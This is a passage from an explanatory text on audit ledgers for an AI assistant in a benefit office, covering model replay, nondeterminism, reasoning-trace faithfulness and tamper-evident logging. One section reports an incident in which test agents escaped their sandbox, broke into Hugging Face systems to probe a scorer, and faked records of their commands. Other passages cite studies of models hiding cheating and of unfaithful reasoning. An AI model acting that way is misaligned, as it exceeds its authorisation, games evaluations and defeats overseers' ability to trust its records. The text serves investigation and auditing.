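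For the payslip that the assistant opened, the office should record both a reference and a hash. The document stays in the document store, where the office already controls access, and the store must keep that exact version until the case's retention period ends. The hash shows whether the file behind the reference has changed. For documents that the assistant didn't open, a hash may be enough if the office can expect claimants to keep their originals.

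Hashes don't protect short pieces of information well. Anyone who obtains the hash of a monthly income can hash every plausible amount until one matches. The office should treat such hashes as personal data and restrict access to them.

### Every case or only the consequential ones

The office doesn't always know which decisions are consequential when it makes them. A claimant whose benefit is granted may receive less than she is owed and notice a year later, or receive too much and face a demand for repayment. Recording only refusals would take less work, and people who receive their benefit rarely complain, but the ledger would then have no entry for cases like these.

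A partial ledger also makes missing entries hard to interpret. In the Cigna case, a missing letter counted as evidence only because the company stated that every PxDx refusal produces one. If the benefit office recorded only some of its cases, a reviewer who found no entry could not tell whether the assistant had played no part or the office had not recorded the case.

Records of favourable decisions are also needed to check how a system behaves overall. Cigna says that 94 percent of the claims its software checks are paid, and nobody could verify that from a file of refusals alone. Keeping favourable decisions can mean storing many more records, however. If the 94 percent figure also held for the two months that ProPublica described, Cigna's software would have checked about 5 million claims to produce 300,000 refusals.

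A good compromise is to create an entry for every case but vary how much it contains. Software can fill in the identifiers, versions, output and human action for all 40,000 monthly claims. The office can limit typed reasons to refusals, reductions and a random sample of other claims for comparison.

### Workload, surveillance and reasons written for auditors

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review every refusal individually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. He was objecting mainly to the effort and expense of reviewing cases, but people raise a similar objection to recording them. Ojewale and colleagues reply that emitters can attach to existing tools with few code changes. This is convincing for technical events but doesn't address the time staff spend explaining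 their decisions.

Even brief interruptions add up. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research on a health system where 53,106 alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly 5 seconds each, and evidence that people ignore up to 96 percent of alerts. If typing a reason takes 30 seconds, the benefit office would spend about 333 hours a month recording reasons for all 40,000 claims. If it refuses or reduces 15 percent of claims, recording reasons for only those 6,000 would take 50 hours.

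A caseworker who refuses a claim should give a reason whether or not the assistant recommended refusal. If the office asked for reasons only when caseworkers disagreed with the assistant, agreeing would be quicker, which could encourage the rubber-stamping that the ledger should help detect.

The worry about surveillance has precedent. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. A later article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, described dashboards that set a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, which medical directors complained was too short to do the job well. A benefit office that records viewing times could easily turn them into similar targets, which would give caseworkers less time to open documents.

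Ojewale and colleagues reply that logs must not become a justification for monitoring workers, and that access to them should be legitimate, proportionate and logged. This principle needs specific rules to have any effect. For example, an appeals officer could see the 48 seconds when reviewing this refusal, while managers could see only figures for whole teams. Managers would find it harder to identify one careless caseworker, but they could still see whether caseworkers often refused cases without opening a document.

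Finally, people who know that an auditor may read their reasons may write whatever sounds safest. A ledger can't prevent this, but it can help the auditor check what they wrote. If a caseworker writes "reviewed all documents" and the human action field shows that they opened none, the auditor can see the contradiction. The office also has to make it safe to answer honestly. If it disciplines everyone who selects "the summary only" but still expects a decision every minute, caseworkers will soon start giving false answers.

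## Rerunning the model and reading its stated reasons

In October, a reviewer can ask the caseworker what happened on 3 March. Asking the assistant is much less useful, because a language model normally keeps no memory of past requests and would compose a new answer from whatever the reviewer showed it. But the office can rerun the assistant on the same claim and read any reasoning the assistant wrote on 3 March.

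### What a replay needs

A replay has to recreate the conditions of the original run. For the benefit claim, the office would need the following:

| What to restore | In the benefit case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Prompt 14 with the claim's details filled in, including the date | If the prompt gives October's date, the assistant may treat a February payslip as too old |
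| Retrieved documents | The text that the software extracted from payslip A | A new search may also find payslip B |
| Tool responses | Whatever the claims system returned that morning | The claims system now lists the claim as refused |
| Model version | model-a-2026-01 | Another version may read the payslip differently |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length of the answer, and the seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices | The output may vary more or stop early |
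| Software environment | Assistant 3.2, the program that runs the model, and the type of processor | Small differences in arithmetic may change the output |

The easiest mistake is to open the claim in the live system and ask for a new recommendation. If someone has rebuilt the search index since March, the assistant may now find both payslips and recommend granting the benefit. A manager could then wrongly conclude that the caseworker had ignored good advice. A proper replay gives the assistant the stored documents and tool responses instead of letting it search again, and prevents it from saving anything to the live claim.

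The example ledger entry covers much of this list, since it identifies the payslip, the prompt and the model. It doesn't include the text the software extracted from payslip A. The office could extract the text again from the stored file, but only if it still had the same extraction software.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools so that investigators can use them. It notes that a failure can also come from the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's input and passes its output to tools. If this code had cut the input short on 3 March, a replay that sent the full text directly to the model would not reproduce the fault.

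### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same input often gives different answers.

The explanation starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Computers do most of a model's arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

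A graphics processor splits the work among many cores, which finish at unpredictable times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, argues that this does not change the order when a model generates text, although many engineers assumed it did. A processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

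The article attributes the differing outputs to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. When the server is busy, the batches are larger and the order of the additions can change. The number of requests can therefore slightly alter the token scores, although other users' text does not enter the claim. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text.

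To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

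The company then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

The experiment is convincing about the cause, because removing the dependence on batch size removed all the variation. The figure of 80 comes from one model and one prompt, so it does not predict how much a benefit assistant's answers would vary. The answers first diverged over a harmless choice of words, so the office should compare the income figure and the recommendation across runs and give less weight to the wording.

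SGLang's developers built the fix into their open-source program for running models within weeks. They reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent, compared with about 62 percent for Thinking Machines' improved version. An office that handles about one claim a minute could easily accept either slowdown. vLLM, a similar program, has since added its own mode that keeps batch size from affecting answers. But if the office rents a model over the internet, only the supplier can turn such a mode on. The guarantee also holds only for the same hardware and software, so a replay on a new processor in 2029 might still differ.

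### Silent updates and retired models

Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Someone who complained about an answer from that week and reran the question a week later would have been testing a different system.

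An office can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model. If its software requests only "model-a", the supplier can substitute a newer version at any time. Requesting "model-a-2026-01" should prevent that, although the supplier might still change a safety filter or the software that runs the model.

A dated version remains available only until the supplier retires it, often with a few months' notice, but the office needs to account for its decisions for 39 months. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes a later replay possible in principle, but does not give customers a right to run a retired model.

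The office could negotiate access to old versions or choose a model whose weights it can download and keep. Failing that, it can rerun every disputed claim when it receives the retirement notice and save the results. It should also run a fixed set of test claims, including some with corrected payslips. If a complaint arrived after the retirement, the office would at least know how often the old version had handled similar test claims correctly.

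### Three tests with different purposes

The simplest test is a single identical rerun. If the assistant again reads 2,600 euros, this supports the ledger entry, because it shows that the recorded document and version are enough to produce the recorded figure. A different result is harder to interpret. The office may have failed to restore part of the original setup, or the assistant's output may vary from run to run.

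Running the model repeatedly helps separate these possibilities because it gives an estimate of how often each output occurs. Rerunning it with one input changed tests whether that input affects the result. This can help show the claimant whether the corrected payslip would have made a difference.

Suppose the office restores the setup of 3 March but supplies both payslips. In 50 runs, the assistant uses the newer one 46 times, or 92 percent. With only 50 runs, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

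(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.92, and n is the number of runs, 50. For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. The interval is 0.890 plus or minus 0.078, or about 81 to 97 percent.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. On a server set up to give identical answers, 50 runs would provide no more information than one. The office should also try to reproduce the server's normal load, since a quiet test machine may batch requests differently from a busy live system.

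The test shows that the assistant usually uses the corrected payslip when it has both. But it used the older one in 4 of the 50 runs, a second problem that repairing the search index would not fix. The interval applies only to this claim, so the office would have to test many different claims to estimate the error rate for corrected payslips in general.

The result doesn't establish what happened on 3 March. The audit log shows that the assistant opened only payslip A that morning, so it never had the choice that the 50 runs tested. Without the audit log, the test could have led a reviewer to the wrong cause. Suppose the search misses 2 percent of corrected payslips, and the assistant chooses wrongly 8 percent of the time when it has both payslips. Out of 1,000 claims with a corrected payslip, the search would cause 20 errors and the assistant's choice about 78. A reviewer with only these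 figures would put the odds at about four to one that the assistant had seen both payslips and chosen the wrong one.

To test whether the missing payslip mattered, the office can run the assistant another 50 times with payslip A alone. If it recommends refusal every time, but recommended granting the benefit in the 46 runs where it used payslip B, that would be strong evidence that the missing document changed the recommendation. Adding a document also makes the input longer and may change the order, so the office should repeat the test with the payslips in reverse order.

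### What the assistant wrote about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the office had logged this text, known as a reasoning trace, and it included the sentence "The latest payslip shows 2,600 euros, which is above the ceiling." A reviewer couldn't conclude from this that the assistant had compared the dates of several payslips, because it could have written the same sentence if it had been given only one payslip, or if it had been given two and hadn't compared them.

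The trace is good evidence of what the model wrote but weaker evidence of what led to the recommendation. The model produces its reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. The researchers could detect the omissions because they had run each question both ways, whereas someone reading a single trace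 would have had no reason to suspect them.

Another 2025 study by Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal processing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

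Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only accompanies an answer it could have reached anyway. Models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing on the harder tasks, where they needed the written steps.

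In the benefit case, reading a figure and comparing it with a ceiling is easy for a current model. The assistant probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning to do this, so the trace may be a poor guide to how it chose between two payslips. A trace from a long calculation of irregular earnings would be more reliable.

Training can make reasoning traces less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for writing about cheating, and some models learned to hide the cheating instead of stopping. The office may also receive only a summary of the reasoning, because several suppliers do not give customers the raw text. It should record whether it has the raw text or a summary.

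### Explanations computed afterwards

Feature attributions have similar limits. They assign each input a share of responsibility for an output, often by altering or hiding inputs and measuring how the output changes. They therefore depend on the same conditions as a replay. If an attribution is computed later with a newer model, it explains that model rather than the one that made the decision.

The result also depends on which income the method uses for comparison. The figure of 2,600 euros accounts for the whole refusal when compared with an income of 1,700, but almost none of it when compared with 2,500, which is also above the ceiling. Both results are correct, so the office has to state which comparison it used.

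People can also design a system to mislead these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs that two popular attribution methods create. A supplier is unlikely to do this to a benefit office, but the study shows that an attribution can look reassuring and still be wrong. A reviewer can use an attribution to choose which input to test, then rerun the claim with that input changed.

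### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Investigators used these kinds of evidence after a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The AI agents should have had no access to the internet or to each other, but they found ways to get both and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

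Hugging Face built its timeline of the attack from records of the agents' actions. Schneier (2026) quotes this timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered the records from logs on an outside server that the agents had used, then matched them to its own platform logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse the full log.

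OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The three had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the raw reasoning.

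The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. To see how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

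The agents' reasoning explained behaviour that would have been puzzling from their actions alone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the code that proved a task complete, yet they kept looking for ways to cheat. Their reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents expressed the same belief in messages to each other, so the explanation does not depend on their reasoning alone.

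METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the scorer worked, more than by stealing answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The researchers used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour in which the most agents joined the attack. The software found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 percent.

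These figures support the conclusion only weakly. The researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack more generally as an attempt to solve the evaluation tasks. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test, and the evidence for that is much stronger than for the 60 percent figure.

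Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, inferred from the agent's actions that it "wasn't trying to break things". He told Fortune (2026) that whenever an agent sent a potentially destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. In one of the transcripts that METR examined, the agent wrote that it should not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, which fits his inference. Neither record proves a general intention to avoid damage, but they support each other because they come from different companies' systems.

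The transcripts are also evidence about much newer models than those in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Agents often wrote openly that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to change their written reasoning. METR's researchers were not sure why, but thought it might be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. Such candid reasoning is encouraging for investigators, but it isn't a test of faithfulness, because nobody can count the influences that the agents left out.

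The researchers could not rerun the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but nobody could then test whether the agents would still have attacked if, for example, their tasks had been possible. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that a full investigation should also ask whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation did not cover that question.

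The records also had known defects. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples the researchers found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Most transcripts were missing a little activity. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had enough access to its systems to alter messages, although METR thought it unlikely that they had done so extensively.

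OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted the report.

The researchers gave most weight to a different problem, which was their reliance on AI agents to search and summarise more than a thousand very long transcripts that they could not read themselves. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were analysing. In one case, one of the agents being analysed had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the summary did not make this clear. The researchers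 could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. A reviewer with one disputed benefit claim can avoid this risk by reading the whole trace personally.

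## Building tamper-evident storage

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to consider whether the messages they were reading had been altered by the agents. The reviewer of the benefit claim has a similar problem, because the ledger entry for 3 March is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since. How much protection the entry needs depends on who might want to change it.

An outsider who breaks into the network may want to erase the traces. A caseworker might want a 48-second review to look longer. A database administrator could have the same motive, and can usually edit the stored data directly. The office itself may also want to alter the record, since a ledger full of refusals that nobody checked could lead to large losses in court. The office can protect the record from outsiders and staff, but it can't credibly protect it from itself, because it controls the computers,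 the keys and the people. Someone outside the office therefore has to hold part of the evidence.

All the defences below protect an entry once it is written. They don't correct entries that were false when written or add missing ones.

### Restricted and write-once storage

The simplest defence is to prevent changes. The claims system can enforce the ledger's append-only rule for caseworkers, but an administrator can change the permissions or bypass the system.

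Nobody can change a record once it is on write-once storage. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give writable CDs and paper printouts as examples, and mention that Cliff Stoll, who wrote about tracking an intruder, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They point out that cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted an entry, but preventing the deletion takes hardware of this kind.

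Most write-once storage today is ordinary disks with software that prevents a file from being overwritten before a set date. It is much easier to search than paper, but Crosby and Wallach (2009) note in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the security of such products depends on their working correctly. The office would also have to convince a court that it had switched the protection on before 3 March and never loosened it.

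### Hash chains

With a hash chain, a reviewer can check the entries themselves instead of relying on the storage. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own content and from the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces values too long to follow on paper, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Each of the eight entries contains only the number of seconds a caseworker spent on a claim, and entry five is the disputed refusal.

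| Entry | Seconds | Original hash | Hash after someone rewrites entries five to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 2 | 110 | 265 | 265 |
| 3 | 52 | 907 | 907 |
| 4 | 87 | 436 | 436 |
| 5 | 48, changed to 348 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | 130 | 830 | 930 |
| 7 | 74 | 884 | 584 |
| 8 | 95 | 283 | 183 |

For entry five, 7 × 436 + 48 = 3,100, which gives a hash of 100. Suppose someone changes only the 48 seconds, to 348. A reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 7 × 436 + 348 = 3,400, or a hash of 400, which doesn't match the stored 100. If the person also changes the stored hash to 400, entry five passes the check but entry six fails, because its hash of 830 was calculated from the old hash.

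An administrator who can write to the whole ledger can recompute the remaining hashes through the last entry. Once the hashes of entries five to eight are 400, 930, 584 and 183, every entry matches again and the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

The change can be detected only if someone else has an earlier copy of a hash. Suppose the office sent the hash of entry six, 830, to an outside auditor before the administrator made the change. The rewritten chain has 930 there, so the auditor can tell that something in the first six entries is different. A copy held by a party the record keeper doesn't control is called an anchor. An anchor for entry four alone would not have revealed the change, because that entry's hash is 436 in both versions. With both anchors, the auditor could narrow the change to entry five or six.

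The toy function would be useless in practice because 1,048 seconds would give the same hash as 48. Nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Chains also don't reveal deletions from the end. If someone deletes the last two of eight entries, the remaining six still match. The office should therefore record the chain's entry count in each anchor.

### Signatures and disposable keys

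The administrator could rewrite the chain because recalculating hashes requires no secret. Creating a digital signature does require a secret, the signer's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a separate device holds the private key and signs each new hash, an administrator who can't control the device can't produce a convincing replacement for entry five. The device must also reject a second version of the same entry, or the administrator could submit the forgery for signing.

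A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job faster. It is a short value computed from the data and a secret key that the writer and the checker share, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that this makes logging schemes built on shared keys unsuitable for public audits, while schemes built on public keys need much more computation.

With either method, an intruder who takes over the computer may also get its key and use it to forge old entries. Schneier and Kelsey dealt with this by replacing the key after every entry. In slightly simplified form, the computer calculates:

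Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Eⱼ, Wⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

Eⱼ is the encrypted entry and Wⱼ is its type, so the first line is a hash chain. The second line protects the latest link with the current key, Aⱼ. The third line produces the next key, and the computer then permanently destroys Aⱼ.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the new key doesn't reveal the old one. Suppose an intruder takes over the computer just after entry eight. Its memory contains A₉, which is enough to write entry nine. Rewriting entries five to eight would take A₅ to A₈, which are no longer on the computer. A trusted machine elsewhere has a copy of the first key and can derive the later keys from it to check every entry.

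But whoever holds that first key can forge the entire ledger. If the city office ran the trusted machine itself, the scheme would protect the office from intruders but would not protect a claimant from the office, so an outside auditor should hold the key.

The scheme also allows access to selected entries. Each entry has its own encryption key, which the trusted machine can compute from Aⱼ and the entry's type. The machine could give a claimant's lawyer the key to one entry, which would let the lawyer read that entry but not change it or read the others.

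No method can protect entries written after an intruder takes control of the computer, because the intruder then decides what they contain. Schneier and Kelsey add that a computer with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, since it can send each entry there immediately. Most offices now have such a connection. But sending full entries, even encrypted, would give another organisation a large store of claimants' data, so there is a good case for sending only hashes.

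### Merkle trees

To check entry five against a later anchor in a hash chain, a reviewer has to recalculate every link in between. That is easy with eight entries but clumsy with the 1.56 million decisions the benefit office would hold after 39 months. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log with 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event is in the log might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

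Their prototype uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a very similar tree for public logs of website security certificates, which let a site's owner notice a certificate that someone issued without permission. The tree uses two formulas:

hash of an entry = H(0x00 ‖ d)

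hash of a pair = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose the ledger has eight entries again, and H₅₋₆ stands for the hash that covers entries five and six. To prove that entry five is in the tree, the office supplies the entry and three hashes: H₆, H₇₋₈ and H₁₋₄. The reviewer hashes entry five to get H₅ and then calculates:

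H₅₋₆ = H(0x01 ‖ H₅ ‖ H₆)

H₅₋₈ = H(0x01 ‖ H₅₋₆ ‖ H₇₋₈)

root = H(0x01 ‖ H₁₋₄ ‖ H₅₋₈)

If the result matches the root that an outsider has kept, entry five is the same as when the office lodged that root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it suits appeals well because the claimant can check her own entry without reading anyone else's. H₆ is the hash of another person's entry, so the office should add a random value to each entry before hashing it so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash.

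Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the proof. For n entries, the proof contains at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A ledger of one million records needs 20 hashes, because 19 levels of pairs can cover only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries, while 20 can cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. The office's 1.56 million decisions would need 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

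A consistency proof shows that the office has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose an auditor has the root from when the ledger contained six entries and now receives one for eight. The office supplies H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈, and the auditor calculates both roots:

old root = H(0x01 ‖ H₁₋₄ ‖ H₅₋₆)

new root = H(0x01 ‖ H₁₋₄ ‖ H(0x01 ‖ H₅₋₆ ‖ H₇₋₈))

If someone changed entry five in the meantime, no single value of H₅₋₆ can produce both the old and new roots. The proof needs at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof, so at most 21 for a million records. An auditor can therefore check a month of additions without receiving any claims.

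### How often to anchor, and with whom

Someone who controls the ledger and its keys can rewrite an entry undetected until an outsider receives a root that covers it. If the office lodges a root every midnight, the refusal saved at 09:14:52 has no anchor for the next 14 hours, 45 minutes and 8 seconds. An entry can therefore remain open to undetected change for at most the interval between anchors.

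The table below is calculated for 40,000 monthly decisions arriving evenly around the clock. During working hours, more entries than it shows would be waiting for an anchor.

| Interval | Entries waiting, at most | Anchors in 39 months | Space for their hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 40,000 | 39 | 1.2 kilobytes |
| One day | About 1,330 | About 1,190 | 38 kilobytes |
| One hour | About 56 | About 28,500 | 0.9 megabytes |
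| One minute | About 1 | About 1.7 million | 55 megabytes |

Hourly anchors seem sensible for the benefit office. Someone is probably most tempted to change the entry when the claimant complains, 223 days after the decision, and by then even monthly anchors would expose the change. Shorter intervals matter mainly for catching changes by people who notice their own mistake straight away, such as a caseworker who realises at 09:30 that there was a second payslip.

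A dishonest office could also keep two versions of the ledger and send one root to its auditor and another to the claimant's lawyer. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log keeper can get around the checks in their document by showing different people different versions of the log. Crosby and Wallach recommend that recipients forward the roots they receive to several auditors, or that the log keeper publish each root where everyone can see it.

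A witness requests a consistency proof between each new root and the last one it accepted, and signs the new root only if the proof succeeds. The data-protection authority and a tenants' association could both act as witnesses without seeing any claims. If reviewers accept only roots that both have signed, the office can't maintain a second version of the log unless both witnesses cooperate.

Schneier and Kelsey describe a related arrangement in which several computers record the latest hashes of one another's logs. Two cities could do the same with their benefit ledgers, which would make it hard for either city to change its past entries without the other's help.

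The office could print the latest root, which is 64 characters long, in every decision letter. The letter of 4 March would then commit the office to its ledger as it stood that day, and the claimant could produce the letter in October. Few claimants would understand the number, but a lawyer or advice centre could check it for them, and the office couldn't know which letters people had kept.

Tamper-evident storage works only if someone performs the checks. Crosby and Wallach argue that if a log keeper knows nobody will audit an entry, it can alter that entry undetected, whatever data structure it uses. The office should have its witnesses check every new root automatically and have an auditor request inclusion proofs for a random sample of old decisions.

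### What the protection costs in speed

Two prototypes from 2026 provide recent measurements. Each was built and tested by one independent researcher, so others should repeat the tests before relying on the exact figures.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a Python library that records the steps of an AI-assisted decision in a hash chain. Its six event types are source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation (a human's sign-off). Events link to the earlier ones they depend on, so a reviewer could start from the refusal and work back to payslip A. That path would not lead to payslip B, which the assistant never used, so the reviewer would still need the complete list of documents in the file.

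Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds on average, compared with 0.24 for adding unprotected data to a list in memory. If the office recorded six events per decision, its 240,000 monthly events would take between five and six seconds of processor time. In a second test, the time per event rose from 26.82 microseconds with 100 events to 38.90 with 100,000. The paper calls this effectively constant, although it is a 45% increase. Even at the higher figure, a month's events would take less than ten seconds.

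Nakrani also made 2,000 random alterations, split equally among edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, and the library detected all of them. Nakrani acknowledges that a hash chain detects such changes by design, so the test mainly confirms that the software has no obvious errors. The library has no defence of its own against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain, as the administrator did in the toy example. Nakrani leaves outside anchors to future work.

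The second prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, addresses the risk of losing a record in a crash. Operating systems often buffer saved data, keeping it in memory for a short time before writing it to disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports that, on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, the prototype handled about 27,193 requests a second when it buffered its records, but only about 242 when it forced each record to disk before confirming it.

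Only forced writing, the slower method, guarantees that a confirmed record survives a crash, provided the disk and operating system behave as documented. The program waits until the disk reports that it has the data before sending confirmation. With buffering, the program may confirm that it has saved the refusal while the entry is still in memory, and if the power fails at that moment, the entry is lost. RuntimeGuard's signed receipts record which method was used, so readers can tell a buffered record from a durable one.

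Adding workers did not speed up forced writes, because the prototype saves records strictly in order. The rate stayed near 243 writes a second, while the typical wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to about 32 with eight.

Either rate is far more than the benefit office needs. Even if all 40,000 of its monthly decisions fall within office hours, it makes only about one every 15 seconds. At 242 a second, the prototype could save the whole month's decisions in under three minutes. The office should therefore force every entry to disk before the claims system tells the caseworker that the decision is final.

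RuntimeGuard also groups its records into signed Merkle trees, and building one for 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. It never accepts a public key just because the key is stored beside the signature, since an attacker could replace both. Beshane acknowledges that, unless outsiders have seen the newer roots, RuntimeGuard can't detect someone restoring an older, valid copy of the whole ledger or a key holder keeping two versions. Beshane also admits that the released software did not reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper on the system, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

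Speed is a much bigger concern for a security audit log that records every request programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. The peer-reviewed paper *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system for such logs. Some older loggers queue events before protecting them, which gives a fast intruder time to alter the queue. Nitro computes a MAC for each event immediately and then replaces the key, much as Schneier and Kelsey proposed.

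Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary use. Under the heaviest load, it lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of events, depending on the test, while QuickLog2, the best earlier system of its type, lost between 31 and 98 percent. Another fast logger lost between 10 and 52 percent when Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptography to it. Cryptography protects only the events that reach it, so a buyer should ask how many events a tamper-evident log drops when the system is busy.

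Nitro also addresses deletion at the end of a log. It encrypts the intermediate MACs it saves to storage, because an intruder who could read them might delete the latest events and restore an older MAC that matched the remaining ones. As in the 1998 scheme, the auditor shares the starting secret and has to be trustworthy.

### Where to keep the ledger

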